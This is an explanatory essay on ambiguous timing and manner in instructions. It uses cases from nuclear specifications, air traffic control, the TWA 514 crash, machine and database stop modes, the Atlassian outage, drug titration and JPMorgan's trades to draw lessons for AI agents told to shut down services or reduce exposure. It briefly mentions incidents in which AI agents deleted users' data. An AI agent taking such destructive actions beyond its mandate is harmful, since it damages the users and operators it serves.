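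The NRC staff favoured moving to a safer condition at once because, in their view, the plant can safely stay in its current condition only while the verified fact is true. The instructor had also found a passage in the NRC's explanatory text that supported waiting. Under that passage, a high charging current is a sign of further battery trouble only if it is still high when the 12 hours run out. The staff asked the industry for its opinion.

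An agent could face the same problem if its operator wrote "verify within an hour that payments are going through, otherwise shut it down" and it found failures after five minutes. The staff's reasoning suggests looking at what the check is for. If it protects customers, the agent should stop the service immediately. If the operator meant the hour to give engineers time for a repair, stopping early would take that time away.

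### Marking the type of step

A procedure writer can also make clear how an instruction relates to time. The DOE's *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (1992), written for US Department of Energy facilities, separates several types of step, including these:

- **Conditional:** the user acts if a condition holds. The writer puts the condition first, after IF or WHEN, and the action after THEN.
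- **Continuous:** the user watches for a condition throughout a stated part of the procedure and acts whenever it occurs. The wording begins "IF at any time while performing" and names the steps.
- **Time-dependent:** the action must last a certain time or finish within one.
- **Repeated:** the user performs the action again and again, either at intervals or until something happens, as in "Vary input signal until switch SW-1-7 trips."

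The distinction between conditional and continuous steps settles the earlier question about "If exposure goes above two million, reduce it." If the step is conditional, the agent checks exposure once and perhaps makes one round of sales, but if it is continuous, the agent keeps monitoring exposure. The DOE also required writers to tell the user when a continuous or repeated step ends. Without that, an agent could keep selling under a rule that its operator meant for only one week.

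For a time-dependent step, the DOE had the worker calculate a deadline before starting. In its example, four steps must take no more than 20 minutes. The worwrites down the starting time, adds 20 minutes, records the result as the deadline, and notes the finishing time at the end. If the worker finishes late, the whole sequence must be repeated. The procedure therefore specifies what to do if the deadline is missed, which "shut it down by six" does not. An agent given that instruction, with payments still clearing at 5:59, has to choose between missing the deadline and cutting them off. The DOE let writers omit the record-keeping where the time limit was obvious from the step, such as checking that a generator starts within 12 seconds.

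The DOE also banned joining conditions with "unless", "except", "but" or "only", and advised against mixing AND with OR. The instruction "If the market falls or volume dries up and it is after three, sell" could mean that the time matters in both cases or only in the second.

The DOE also told writers to avoid vague adverbs. *Best Practice in Procedure Formatting* (2021), from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, gives the same advice with an example: "Open valve for 10 seconds", not "for a short time". But one of the DOE's own model steps has the worker report a failed test to the shift manager "as soon as practical", presumably because no number of minutes would suit every case. A number can also be wrong. One reason people ignore procedures, according to HPOG, is that they couldn't finish in time if they followed them to the letter.

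The DOE has since cancelled the guide, including its last amended version, *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (1998). After talking to field staff and contractors, it concluded that the 2011 revisions of two Procedure Professionals Association standards, the *Procedure Writers' Manual* and the *Procedure Process Description*, did the job adequately. Sandia's newer *Technical Procedures Writer's Guide*, by Greenwald-Yarnell, Gilmore and Schutte, defines a set of action verbs and lists common error traps. The DOE's step types are still a convenient way to sort instructions, but they are no longer a DOE standard.

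### A default for climbing and descending

Procedure writers can take weeks over a sentence. An air traffic controller has a few seconds on a busy radio channel, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes much of what the controller leaves out. Its Aeronautical Information Manual tells pilots how to fly an instruction such as "descend and maintain six thousand". Under the chapter section on clearances, the FAA's *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* (2015), the pilot should:

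1. start promptly on acknowledging the instruction;
2. descend at the best rate for the aircraft until 1,000 feet above the assigned altitude;
3. cover the last 1,000 feet at between 500 and 1,500 feet per minute;
4. tell the controller if at any time the aircraft can't manage 500 feet per minute;
5. tell the controller about any need to level off on the way, except at two heights where pilots commonly do so to slow down.

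Under these rules, a pilot at 10,000 feet who hears "six thousand" begins at once, descends to 7,000 feet at whatever rate suits the aircraft, and takes between 40 seconds and two minutes to descend the last 1,000 feet. The same rules apply to a climb. Angle of Attack's *AIM DECODED*, a study aid for pilots, still gives the same figures.

This default puts numbers on Grice's "reasonable dispatch." The FAA explains that controllers plan traffic around what they expect pilots to do, so an unexpected level-off can disrupt other flights. A pilot in a heavy aircraft doesn't have to refuse the instruction or ask permission to go slowly, but must tell the controller once the rate falls below 500 feet per minute.

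Controllers can change the default by adding a few words.

| Wording | When to start | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| "Descend and maintain" | Promptly | Best rate, then 500 to 1,500 feet per minute |
| "At pilot's discretion" | Whenever the pilot wishes | Any rate |
| "Expedite" | Promptly, as usual | About the best rate possible without unusual handling |
| "Immediately" | At once, because danger is imminent | Quickly, with no figure given |

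In air traffic control, "expedite" refers to pace, and controllers normally give a reason for it. They use "immediately" when safety depends on a quick response. In a nuclear specification, "immediately" comes with a reminder to stay in control. An agent that has learned both uses of "immediately" can't tell from the word alone which one its operator means.

A controller can also combine wordings, telling a pilot to "descend now" to one altitude and allowing "pilot's discretion" below another. The pilot must then begin the first part of the descent promptly but can choose when and how to make the second. If the controller says only that the aircraft must cross a certain point at 6,000 feet, the pilot can choose how to get there. Similarly, "reduce exposure to two million by Friday's close" would let a trading agent choose its own pace.

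"At pilot's discretion" doesn't mean quite the same thing everywhere. *"When Ready" vs "At Pilot's Discretion"* (2014), from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, explains that in many parts of the world the two phrases are interchangeable, and both let the pilot carry out the instruction at any later time. In US airspace, "at pilot's discretion" also lets the pilot level off temporarily during the climb or descent, but not return to an altitude the aircraft has left. Elsewhere, the climb or descent must be continuous once it begins. *Use of AT PILOTS DISCRETION and WHEN READY* (2022), an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, warns that a controller outside the US might agree to a descent "at pilot's discretion" without realising what an American pilot takes this to allow. Because the phrase is standard, neither would see a reason to ask what the other meant.

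### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 was flying to Washington National Airport when strong crosswinds stopped landings there, so the captain diverted to Dulles. The aircraft was level at 7,000 feet and 44 nautical miles from the airport when the controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12 without giving an altitude. According to the FAA's later account, *Boeing 727-231*, the captain said "Eighteen hundred is the bottom", and the first officer said "Start down." The aircraft hit Mount Weather in cloud at roughly 1,670 feet, about 25 miles from Dulles, killing everyone on board.

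Clearance for an approach allows a pilot to fly a charted route down towards the runway. The approach included a descent to 1,800 feet, so the only open question was whether that descent could begin at once or only after passing Round Hill, a navigation point closer to the airport. The chart did little to settle this. Its side view showed 1,800 feet at a point six miles out and nothing further away, while the overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet on the route from Front Royal to Round Hill.

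During the descent, the captain noticed the 3,400-foot minimum altitude. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), he decided that it didn't apply, because the aircraft wasn't on that route and the controller had cleared the approach. He believed that a controller watching by radar would withhold the clearance, or add an altitude limit, unless the crew could safely descend all the way. He was making the kind of inference Grice described, assuming that the controller knew about any dangerous high ground and would mention it, and so taking the controller's silence to mean that there was none.

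The controller assumed that the crew would follow the minimum altitudes on the chart. In the FAA's view, the crew was navigating on its own along a radio bearing and was responsible for staying clear of the ground. Reading the clearance back, as pilots do to catch mishearings, would not have revealed the problem, because both sides agreed on the wording.

Part of the captain's belief had a basis in the controllers' handbook. Its instructions were for controllers to add an altitude limit or delay the clearance if high ground prevented an unrestricted descent. But this applied to "radar arrivals", a term the handbook didn't define, and FAA witnesses testified that Flight 514 wasn't one. The Government Printing Office sold the handbook to the public, but the FAA didn't routinely give it to crews, and FAA witnesses thought pilots didn't need to know its details.

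A published default had once covered this point. In February 1970 the pilots' manual included an instruction to start down to the approach altitude as soon as possible after receiving an approach clearance. The FAA deleted the sentence that May but left out the mark that normally showed a change on the page, and some pilots didn't notice the deletion. The NTSB put more weight on the way pilots had come to rely on radar controllers for their altitudes, and it didn't trace this captain's belief to the old sentence.

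TWA had also warned the FAA in July 1970 that the uncertainty was potentially disastrous and that pilots, controllers and inspectors had to agree completely on what such a clearance permitted. In December the FAA issued an internal notice urging controllers to be careful, but cancelled it six months later. About six weeks before the crash, another airline's crew made the same early descent to 1,800 feet at Dulles and landed safely. They reported it through their company's anonymous scheme, and the company warned its own pilots.

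Half an hour before the crash, another crew received a similar clearance far from the airport. The pilot asked for the minimum altitude at that position. The controller gave it and offered a radar-guided approach, and the flight landed without trouble.

The five board members split three to two on the cause. The majority named the crew's decision to descend, but attributed it to unclear procedures and to each side misunderstanding the other's responsibilities. They added that the chart's overhead view should have shown the captain that 1,800 feet wasn't safe. They also criticised the FAA for failing to act on confusion it had known about for years.

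Francis McAdams and a second member, Haley, dissented. They saw no problem with the terminology. They thought the controller had failed to give an altitude limit that the handbook required, and the pilot had failed either to stay above the 3,300-foot minimum for that sector or to ask. Their case depended on the flight being a radar arrival, which depended on whether it was already on its "final approach course". Controllers had testified that the bearing it was following was that course, and an FAA official agreed that such a course could conceivably be 85 miles long. Isabel Burgess, in the majority, replied that a controller had directed the flight to a bearing that merely coincided with the course, without using the words "final approach course".

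The dissenters found a weakness in the majority's report, which accepted that the rules allowed controllers to treat the flight as a nonradar arrival but held that they should have treated it as a radar arrival. But the dissenters' claim that the terms were clear is hard to believe. After almost a year of investigation, the five members still couldn't agree on the flight's category, and the captain had never been told that the category mattered.

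After the accident, the FAA revised its procedures so that controllers would issue altitude restrictions during approaches of this kind, which give the pilot no vertical guidance. It rewrote the regulation on what pilots may do after receiving a clearance for such an approach, and added that a pilot who is uncertain what a clearance means must ask immediately. It also published a definition of "final approach course". *Landmark Accidents Cleared for the Approach*, a retrospective by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, attributes the addition of a glossary to the pilots' manual to the accident.

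Other changes were meant to catch a misunderstanding before it became fatal. The FAA ordered airlines to fit ground proximity warnings, began modifying its radar system to alert controllers when an aircraft strayed from its expected altitude, and set up a system for reporting incidents. The board wanted to extend the shared rules to include a single vocabulary and book of procedures for pilots and controllers. In a separate list of recommendations, the NTSB also asked the FAA to require controllers to give safety advisories, which had been left to their discretion.

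### What AI agents can borrow

An operator could adopt much of this in a page of notes. The notes might define "immediately" as refusing new payments at once and allowing 20 minutes for those already in progress to clear. The operator should also specify when a deadline starts running. If an agent reads "within the hour" 40 minutes after the operator sent it, the agent could have either 20 minutes left or 60. A default for trading could follow the FAA's pattern by having the agent begin within five minutes, keep each order small relative to the market, and report if sales fall below a set amount per hour. The reporting threshold is especially useful because it lets the agent work unsupervised until the default stops working.

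The shared training is much harder to copy. Pilots and controllers learn their phrases before they work with each other, so a controller who says "descend and maintain" can predict what the pilot will do. The operator of a payments service has had no such training. A developer can write defaults into an agent's instructions, but the agent may follow them correctly and still surprise an operator who has never seen them. That operator is like the TWA captain, who was subject to a handbook that the FAA hadn't routinely given to crews.

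Some aviation rules would do harm if only the agent knew them. When a controller changes or restates the altitude a pilot must maintain, this cancels any earlier altitude restrictions the controller doesn't repeat. Suppose a manager writes "reduce exposure, but don't sell the bonds" at nine o'clock and "reduce exposure to two million" at eleven. Under the aviation rule, the second message would let the agent sell the bonds. Hardly any manager would mean that, so the agent should keep the restriction unless it and the manager have agreed otherwise.

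Defaults can also change without the operator noticing, as they did for pilots in May 1970. A new version of an agent might start shutdowns faster than the old one, or interpret "soon" differently, while the operator keeps writing the same messages. Developers who change such behaviour should tell operators directly, and an agent that keeps notes on past instructions should record which default it applied.

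Aviation defaults also cover a narrow set of actions. A descent to 6,000 feet ends at the same altitude whatever the aircraft. An operator who tells an AI agent to "shut it down" might mean a payments service, a test server or an advertising campaign, and no single default would suit all three. Operators would do better to set a separate default for each system.

After the crash, the US Air Force made an emergency change to its manual, telling military pilots with an approach clearance to stay at their last assigned altitude until they were established on the published final approach course. Pilots can follow this default without working out what the controller meant, and it would have kept Flight 514 at 7,000 feet while the captain asked. An agent can likewise leave things as they are when that is safe, as it usually is for a portfolio in a quiet market. But a payments service that is charging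 customers twice does more damage the longer it runs, so it needs a different default, such as refusing new payments until the operator replies.

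## How technical standards and medical orders fix manner

A stop can end in several conditions, unlike a descent to an assigned altitude. A machine can stop with its power on or off, a reactor can stop hot or cold, and a database can stop cleanly or in a state that needs repair. Engineers have separate names for these outcomes, so they can order one without describing it. In hospitals, the right dose of some drugs depends on how the patient responds, so orders for them let a nurse vary the dose within stated limits.

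### Stopping a machine

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines three categories of stop in its standard for the electrical equipment of machines. They differ in what happens to the power of the actuators, meaning the motors and other parts that produce movement. In the British edition, IEC's *BS EN 60204-1:2018* (2018), the categories are:

- **Category 0:** the power goes off immediately, which IEC calls an uncontrolled stop.
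- **Category 1:** the machine uses its power to come to a controlled stop, and the power then goes off.
- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on.

The categories can also affect the path a machine takes as it stops. A robot in a category 2 stop keeps to its planned path, according to *Stop Categories*, a page from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots.

A category 0 stop begins fastest, but the machine may take longer to come to rest than it would with another category. With the power off, a motor can no longer brake the parts it drives, so a heavy wheel may go on turning for some time. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of a manufacturer's manual, warns users to stay out of the machine's working area while it coasts to a halt. Cutting the power can also release whatever the power was holding up. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers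 to ensure that a power failure doesn't cause a machine to drop or throw a moving part or a piece it is holding.

IEC lets designers choose between categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop button after assessing the machine's risks, so the button may not cut the power immediately. It must stop the dangerous movement "as quickly as practicable without creating other hazards". Designers can leave the power on after the machine has stopped if removing it would add a risk, provided that the machine monitors itself and cuts the power safely if it fails to stay still. The EU regulation exempts some machines from having an emergency stop, including those on which the button wouldn't shorten the stopping time or otherwise help with the danger.

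For the payments service, killing every process resembles a category 0 stop. Refusing new payments, letting pending ones clear and then switching off the servers resembles category 1, and doing the same but leaving the servers on resembles category 2. An operator could choose one of these for emergencies when setting up the service. A machine's designers also choose in advance, so someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller only has to press the button.

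IEC also requires an emergency stop to remain in force until someone resets it by hand at the device that triggered it. The reset only permits a restart, and someone must then start the machine separately. Likewise, an agent that shuts down the payments service because of a fraud alert should not restart it merely because the alert has cleared.

A machine under wireless control must stop automatically if it loses contact with its controls for longer than a set time. IEC notes that it may first have to move to a predetermined state, since halting where it is could create a new danger. Restoring the connection must not restart the machine. An agent that loses its price feed halfway through a series of sales needs a similar rule. Stopping immediately could be the wrong choice if the agent has sold some holdings but not yet closed the hedges on them.

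The EU regulation also requires that, where several machines work together, the stop controls can stop related equipment as well if its continued operation may be dangerous. Similarly, a billing system that keeps sending charges to a stopped payments service might build up thousands of them, which would all go through when the service restarts. An agent told to shut down one service may therefore need to stop related services too.

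### Hot and cold shutdown

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so staff still have to cool a reactor that is shut down. In hot shutdown the reactor's water stays hot, and at many plants the steam generators used in normal operation can still carry the heat away. In cold shutdown the water is much cooler, and the plant relies on a separate shutdown cooling system. US technical specifications number these states. At plants designed by Combustion Engineering, hot shutdown is Mode 4 and cold shutdown is Mode 5.

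The technical specifications for Combustion Engineering nuclear plants used to require cold shutdown for a long list of faults. Reactor owners argued that getting there was itself a risk. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Transmittal of Revised Risk-Informed End State Travelers* (2009), a submission from the owners' joint group, cites past events in which entering and running shutdown cooling carried a non-negligible risk of core damage. The owners' analysis found that, for the faults in question, staying in hot shutdown was at least as safe as going on to cold shutdown. The NRC approved that analysis in July 2001, and the resulting change affected 26 specifications.

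The owners had a commercial interest in the change, since their form lists shorter outages as the benefit. But the NRC attached conditions, and plants that adopted the change had to commit to assessing the risk when they used the new end state. After NRC staff asked about faults that disabled a safety function completely, the owners found that the original analysis didn't cover that case for two specifications. For those two, they kept cold shutdown for a complete loss and allowed hot shutdown for lesser faults.

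The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also considered letting staff wait longer before beginning a shutdown. When certain safety functions fail, staff have one hour to prepare for an orderly shutdown, partly so that they can coordinate the loss of electricity with grid operators. *Technical Specification Improvement for Combustion Engineering Plants to Risk-Inform Requirements* (2006), a request for comments, describes a proposal that would have replaced the hour with 4 to 72 hours, depending on how much the failed system mattered to safety. If both high-pressure systems for injecting cooling water failed, staff would have 4 hours to restore one. If both containment sprays failed, staff would have 12 hours, or 72 if a set of air coolers was still available to do part of the same job.

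The aim was to avoid unnecessary shutdowns and the risks of changing from one state to another. In the battery example, NRC staff instead favoured moving to a safer condition at once. An agent has to consider both the danger of staying in the current state and the danger of changing it.

For a payments service, hot shutdown might mean that the servers are running but refuse payments, and cold shutdown might mean that they are off. Restarting them could involve reloading security keys and reconnecting to each bank, and any of those steps might fail, so hot shutdown is usually better during a short fault. It is a poor choice if an intruder controls the servers, because the intruder could turn payments back on.

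The same mode number can mean different things in different reactor designs. The preferred end state is Mode 4 at Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox plants but Mode 3 at boiling-water reactors. A company with several services could have the same problem if each team numbered its own shutdown levels.

### Stopping a database

On Unix-like operating systems, people stop a program by sending it a signal. The termination signal, SIGTERM, gives the program a chance to finish its work and clean up, while the kill signal, SIGKILL, ends it without that chance. PostgreSQL's *Shutting Down the Server* describes the widely used database's three shutdown modes, each with its own signal.

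| Mode | Signal | Work in progress | Next start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart | SIGTERM | Current users finish normally, and the server refuses new ones | Normal |
| Fast | SIGINT | The server aborts current transactions and disconnects users | Normal |
| Immediate | SIGQUIT | All processes end without the usual shutdown work; after five seconds the server sends SIGKILL to any that remain | The server recovers by replaying its log |

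A transaction is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. When a fast shutdown aborts one, the database discards the partial changes and someone has to submit the whole transaction again. An immediate shutdown leaves more to do later, because the server has to reconstruct its last consistent state from a log of recent changes before it can resume work. PostgreSQL recommends this mode only for emergencies.

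In a smart shutdown, the server waits for every user to disconnect, so a single forgotten session could keep it running all night. "Shut it down gracefully" doesn't limit that delay. An operator can limit it by combining modes, for example by asking for a smart shutdown, then a fast one if the server is still running ten minutes later.

PostgreSQL advises against stopping the server with SIGKILL, the harshest method. The signal ends the supervising process before it can pass anything on to its subprocesses, so some may keep running until staff find and kill them one at a time. A gentler method would have stopped them all. SIGKILL also prevents the server from releasing some of the computer's shared memory.

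The names of these signals don't reliably indicate what they do. SIGTERM sent to the supervising process lets current users finish, but during a fast shutdown the supervisor sends the same signal to its own subprocesses, which then abort their transactions. Administrators can send any of these signals, even the gentlest, with the `kill` command. A database administrator who writes "kill the server" might therefore mean any of the three modes, although "kill it" in a company chat may suggest an abrupt stop.

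Transactions also protect only what is inside the database. Suppose the payments service has told a bank to send money, and a fast shutdown aborts the transaction just before the database records the payment. The money still moves, but the database has no record of it, so the service might pay again after the restart. Before choosing a shutdown mode, an agent should check whether any work in progress affects systems that the database can't roll back.

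### When the fastest stop is the safest

An abrupt stop is the right choice if a system's operation is doing serious harm that would continue during a controlled stop. If an intruder is copying card numbers from the payments servers, the intruder will get more of the numbers while pending payments clear. An abrupt stop may also be the only choice if a fault has disabled whatever would carry out a controlled one. A motor can't brake under power when its controller has failed, and a database that has stopped responding can't finish its sessions.

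In many other cases, a controlled stop ends most of the harm just as quickly. If the payments service is charging every new customer twice, refusing new payments prevents further double charges immediately, and the rest of the shutdown can be slow. But some pending payments may be duplicates, and letting them clear would complete the double charge, so the agent should hold the pending payments and check them for duplicates before releasing any. Letting payments finish is a sensible default for a healthy service, but the agent needs to know what the fault is before applying that default to a faulty one.

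### The Atlassian outage

Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track their work, and related products. After building the functions of a separate app, Insight – Asset Management, into one version of Jira, Atlassian wanted to remove the old app from its customers' sites. A site contains all the products a customer has licensed. On 5 April 2022, engineers ran a script to remove the app, but it deleted 883 entire sites. Atlassian (2022) reported that this affected 775 customers, some of whom lost access for up to 14 days. Its earlier figure of about 400 had excluded many inactive, free or small accounts.

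The team that wanted the app removed had given the team running the script the identifiers of the sites instead of those of the app on each site. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted the matching app or site without warning.

Three checks failed to catch the mistake. Reviewers looked at which function the script called and how, but didn't check what the identifiers referred to. A test on a practice system couldn't reveal the error because those identifiers didn't exist there. The engineers then ran the script on 30 real sites, where it correctly removed only the app. They had collected the identifiers for those 30 before the misunderstanding, so the successful trial provided no evidence about the other 883. An agent that tries an action on a small sample should draw the sample from the list it is about to use.

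The script ran for 23 minutes and deleted about one site every 1.6 seconds. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions followed a standard procedure. A customer reported a problem after eight minutes, but staff took another hour to connect the report with the script. At a steady pace, the script would have deleted about a third of the sites by the time of the report.

During the outage, the company's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, published an account that described a second error. He wrote that the company had needed to "deactivate" the old app and had used an existing script to do it, according to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*. The script had two modes, he explained in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022). One marked data for deletion, so that staff could recover it, and the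 other deleted it permanently, which the company sometimes had to do for legal compliance. The engineers used the wrong mode as well as the wrong identifiers.

The wrong identifiers made the script act on the wrong targets, and the wrong mode made the deletions hard to undo. In the right mode, the script would still have taken down hundreds of sites, but staff could presumably have restored them much sooner. "Deactivate" fits a recoverable removal better than a permanent one, but neither account shows that anyone misread the word, and Atlassian's later review uses "delete" throughout and doesn't mention the mode. The outage is therefore better evidence that deletion should be recoverable by default than that a particular verb is dangerous.

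Atlassian had backups and limited the final loss to the last five minutes of data. But it had prepared to restore one deleted site at a time, and now it had to restore hundreds. Its first method created a new site for each old one, took about 70 steps, and needed around 48 hours for each batch. A second method reused the old identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps, and took about 12 hours per site. An agent that considers an action reversible should also consider how long it would take to reverse at the scale involved.

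The deletions had also removed the site addresses and contact details that Atlassian used to handle support requests. Most affected customers couldn't use the normal online form, which required a valid site address, and the company didn't have a complete list of people to notify. Similarly, an operator may be unable to object to an agent's mistake if the agent has just shut down the chat system they both use.

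Atlassian responded by blocking bulk deletion of sites and planning "soft deletes", which keep data recoverable for a set period before permanently removing it. Staff would have to deactivate something before deleting it, test that they could restore it, and try the procedure on Atlassian's own sites before using it on a customer's. In a follow-up that November, Atlassian (2022) said it had reduced the number of services that could delete data and was preparing a control called "Site Delayed Deletion".

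### Drug orders with limits

A doctor often can't know in advance how much of a drug a patient in intensive care will need. The doctor can order an infusion and let a nurse raise or lower the rate according to the patient's response, a process called titration. Such an order leaves the final dose open on purpose. The Joint Commission's *Medication Administration*, guidance from a body that accredits US hospitals, requires it to include:

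- the name of the drug and its route into the body;
- the starting rate;
- the size of each change in rate;
- how often the nurse may make a change;
- the maximum rate;
- a measurable goal, such as a score on a sedation scale, which may be in a separate order.

In the Commission's example, the nurse starts at 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, changes the rate by 5 every five minutes until the patient reaches the goal, and never exceeds 60. Reaching the maximum takes ten changes, or at least 50 minutes. The order sets how quickly the dose can rise and where it must stop, but not the patient's final dose.

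The choice of verb also matters. *Medication Titration Survey Poster* reproduces a version of the example with "Increase by 5" instead of the "Titrate by 5" on the Commission's page. "Titrate" also lets the nurse lower the rate if the patient becomes too heavily sedated.

The dialysis company DaVita gives nearly the same list in its guide to the hospital rules (2026). The guide also calls for a written policy on what staff should do when an order is incomplete, illegible or unclear. Operators could write a similar policy for their agents, since no form will prevent every omission.

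Nurses objected to the detail after the Commission revised its requirements in 2017. *Study: Joint Commission titration standards introduce patient safety concerns*, from the nursing-leadership organisation AONL, summarises a survey in the *American Journal of Critical Care*. The researchers noted that nurses had titrated drugs as part of their normal work for decades, and concluded that the standards harmed working conditions, created moral dilemmas and raised concerns about patient safety.

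The Commission's example shows how full specification can delay care. If a patient gets worse quickly, the nurse may judge that the rate should rise by 20 now, but the order allows only 5 now and another 5 in five minutes. The nurse can call for a new order while the patient waits, or break the rules by exceeding the order. A survey of nurses can show that they face this choice and find it distressing, but not how many patients are harmed.

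Baker, Campbell and Petrovic defend complete orders in *Proper Titration Orders Are Essential for Patient Safety*. They point out that the most frequent errors with these infusions are missing limits and failure to keep to limits, and that the resulting overdoses probably help explain why infusion errors do more harm than other drug errors. A complete order corrects the first error but does not directly address the second, and more detailed limits give staff more ways to depart from the order.

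Inspection results suggest that such departures are common. Pharmacy Practice News (2022) reports on Joint Commission surveys of 1,355 institutions between January 2020 and September 2021. The most frequent problem, at 49 per cent, was not giving a drug as ordered, and complex titration orders were a common cause. Another 15 per cent of institutions had no written policy on what a drug order must contain. However, the 49 per cent covers all kinds of drug orders, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the ordered dose or the dose the nurse gave was better.

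The Joint Commission clarified its expectations in 2020. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Improving management of titratable infusions in the ICU* cites that clarification in describing a project that tracked how often nurses' changes followed the instructions. The Commission's guidance now lets hospitals use ranges for the starting rate, the step, the interval and the goal, unless hospital policy or state law forbids them, but it doesn't list the maximum. For urgent cases that need many quick changes, the Commission's companion page, also titled *Medication Administration*, lets nurses record a series of changes together.

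Vanderbilt University Medical Center began allowing a range of starting rates for some infusions in June 2023. VUMC's *Initial rate ranges for titratable infusions* (2023) explains that nurses can then choose the best starting dose for each patient. VUMC also expects the rates that nurses record to match their orders more often. Part of that improvement would occur because a rate that used to break the rule might now fall inside the range.

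Ranges let two nurses treat the same patient quite differently while both follow the order. Suppose an order allows a starting rate of 5 to 10, with changes of 2 to 5 every five minutes. After three increases, a cautious nurse could have the patient on 11 and a bolder one on 25. The difference may be what the doctor wanted if the patient's response guides each choice, but if it comes from the nurses' habits, the dose depends on who is on duty.

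### Writing "reduce exposure" as a titration order

A fund manager who doesn't know how much to sell could give a trading agent an order in the same form. The figures in the right-hand column are invented for a portfolio with three million dollars of exposure.

| Element | The Commission's example | "Reduce exposure" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute | Sell $100,000 of shares |
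| Step | Change the rate by 5 | Sell another $50,000 |
| Interval | Every five minutes | Every 15 minutes |
| Maximum | 60 | $1.2 million sold in total |
| Goal | A target response or score | Exposure of $2 million |

If each dollar of sales removes a dollar of exposure, the agent will reach the goal after the first sale and 18 more, which takes four and a half hours. The maximum is there in case the measurement fails. If the exposure figure froze at three million, the agent would never detect that it had reached the goal, and without a maximum it could sell the whole portfolio.

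Selling shares is harder to reverse than changing an infusion rate. A nurse can turn the rate down, although the drug already given may take time to wear off. An agent that has sold too many shares must pay to buy them back, which is a reason to keep early sales small when the market is calm.

During a crash, small steps could be as harmful as the nurses feared. The manager could allow sales of $50,000 to $150,000 at a time, so the agent could finish in an hour and a half at the fastest pace. The order should then specify when to use the larger amount, for example after prices have fallen 3 per cent in a day. Otherwise the pace would depend on what the agent considers an emergency, which the manager may not know.

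## Incidents in which timing or manner was left open

At the end of 2011, managers at JPMorgan Chase gave an order much like "reduce exposure", without specifying a method, a first step or a limit on cost. The bank lost more than six billion dollars. In 2010, a fund company gave a trading program an order with an exact rate of sale but no limit on price or duration, minutes before one of the sharpest falls in the history of US markets. Both orders left out important details, but other things also went wrong, and it takes some work to tell how much of the damage came from the wording. The same is true of incidents in which AI agents deleted their users' data.

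### JPMorgan's order to cut risk-weighted assets

Regulators require banks to hold capital to absorb losses. The amount is proportional to a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier holdings count for more. In December 2011 JPMorgan wanted to lower this total, so its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its finance chief, Douglas Braunstein, told the Chief Investment Office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. The office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs what happened next from documents, recorded calls and interviews. The four London employees at the centre of the events declined to speak to the investigators, so their side comes from emails, recordings and notes of the bank's own interviews.

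The office decided to make the cut in its Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of contracts that work roughly like insurance on company debts. The buyer of a contract pays premiums, and the seller pays out if a company defaults. The buyer is "short" credit, because the buyer gains when companies get into trouble, and the seller is "long". The portfolio was meant to protect the bank against defaults. During 2011 its net size, measured by the amount of debt insured, had grown from $4 billion to $51 billion.

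The people who gave and received the order understood it differently. Dimon told the investigators that he gave no specific instructions and expected only that the office would make the reduction "wisely". Braunstein assumed that the most direct way was to unwind positions, which means selling or cancelling them. Irvin Goldman, who became the office's chief risk officer in January, recalled no discussion of making the portfolio smaller, but recalled an expectation that the office would stop using it as a hedge over the following year.

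It was also unclear how much the traders should reduce the portfolio and how fast. The figures in bank documents and interviews range from $20 billion to $30 billion. Ina Drew, who ran the office, told the traders that they might have to reduce the portfolio "more" and "faster", according to one of them. By 10 January she was writing that they might have "a tad more room". The bank eventually settled on the end of 2012 as the deadline.

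Pace mattered because a trader who has to sell quickly must accept whatever price buyers offer. In late December the traders estimated that unwinding about 35 per cent of the portfolio would cost $516 million and reduce risk-weighted assets by $10 billion. The head trader, Bruno Iksil, also recalled giving an estimate of $400 million for a $25 billion reduction. The $516 million estimate assumed that the traders would sell the same proportion of every position, including those that few people wanted to buy, which may explain part of the difference. One of the managers said that nobody had given the office a budget for the cost. Drew asked whether the traders could make the reduction without a "fire sale".

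The portfolio had made about $400 million when American Airlines went bankrupt in late 2011, and Drew confirmed to the investigators that she told the traders to position it for another gain of that kind. This conflicted with her other aim, because the traders had to keep the protection they had bought. When Eastman Kodak went bankrupt on 19 January, some of that protection had just expired, and the office lost about $50 million. Iksil said the traders were told not to let it happen again.

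### Four scenarios and no record of a choice

On the day of the Kodak bankruptcy, Iksil's supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, emailed Drew a table of four ways to proceed. The options differed in how fast the traders would act and which mathematical model the office would use to calculate its risk-weighted assets.

| Scenario | Model | Pace | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank's | Immediate | $200 million to $300 million |
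| 2 | The bank's | "Opportunistic" | $200 million to $300 million |
| 3 | The office's own | Immediate | $150 million |
| 4, the "target" | The office's own | "Opportunistic" | $100 million |

Martin-Artajo used "opportunistic" to mean that the traders could take their time and wait for good prices. The word mainly removed the time pressure, although it sounds like a description of manner. It set no pace, no interim target and no point at which slow progress would count as failure.

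The choice of model affected the portfolio's risk-weighted assets more than the pace of selling did. The bank's model put them at $40.3 billion, and the office's unfinished model put them at $20.9 billion. Martin-Artajo's email gave the year-end target as $20.5 billion. If the bank had accepted the new model, the office would have almost met the target before the traders sold anything. An order to reduce a measured quantity can always be met by changing how it is measured, unless whoever gives the order also specifies the measure.

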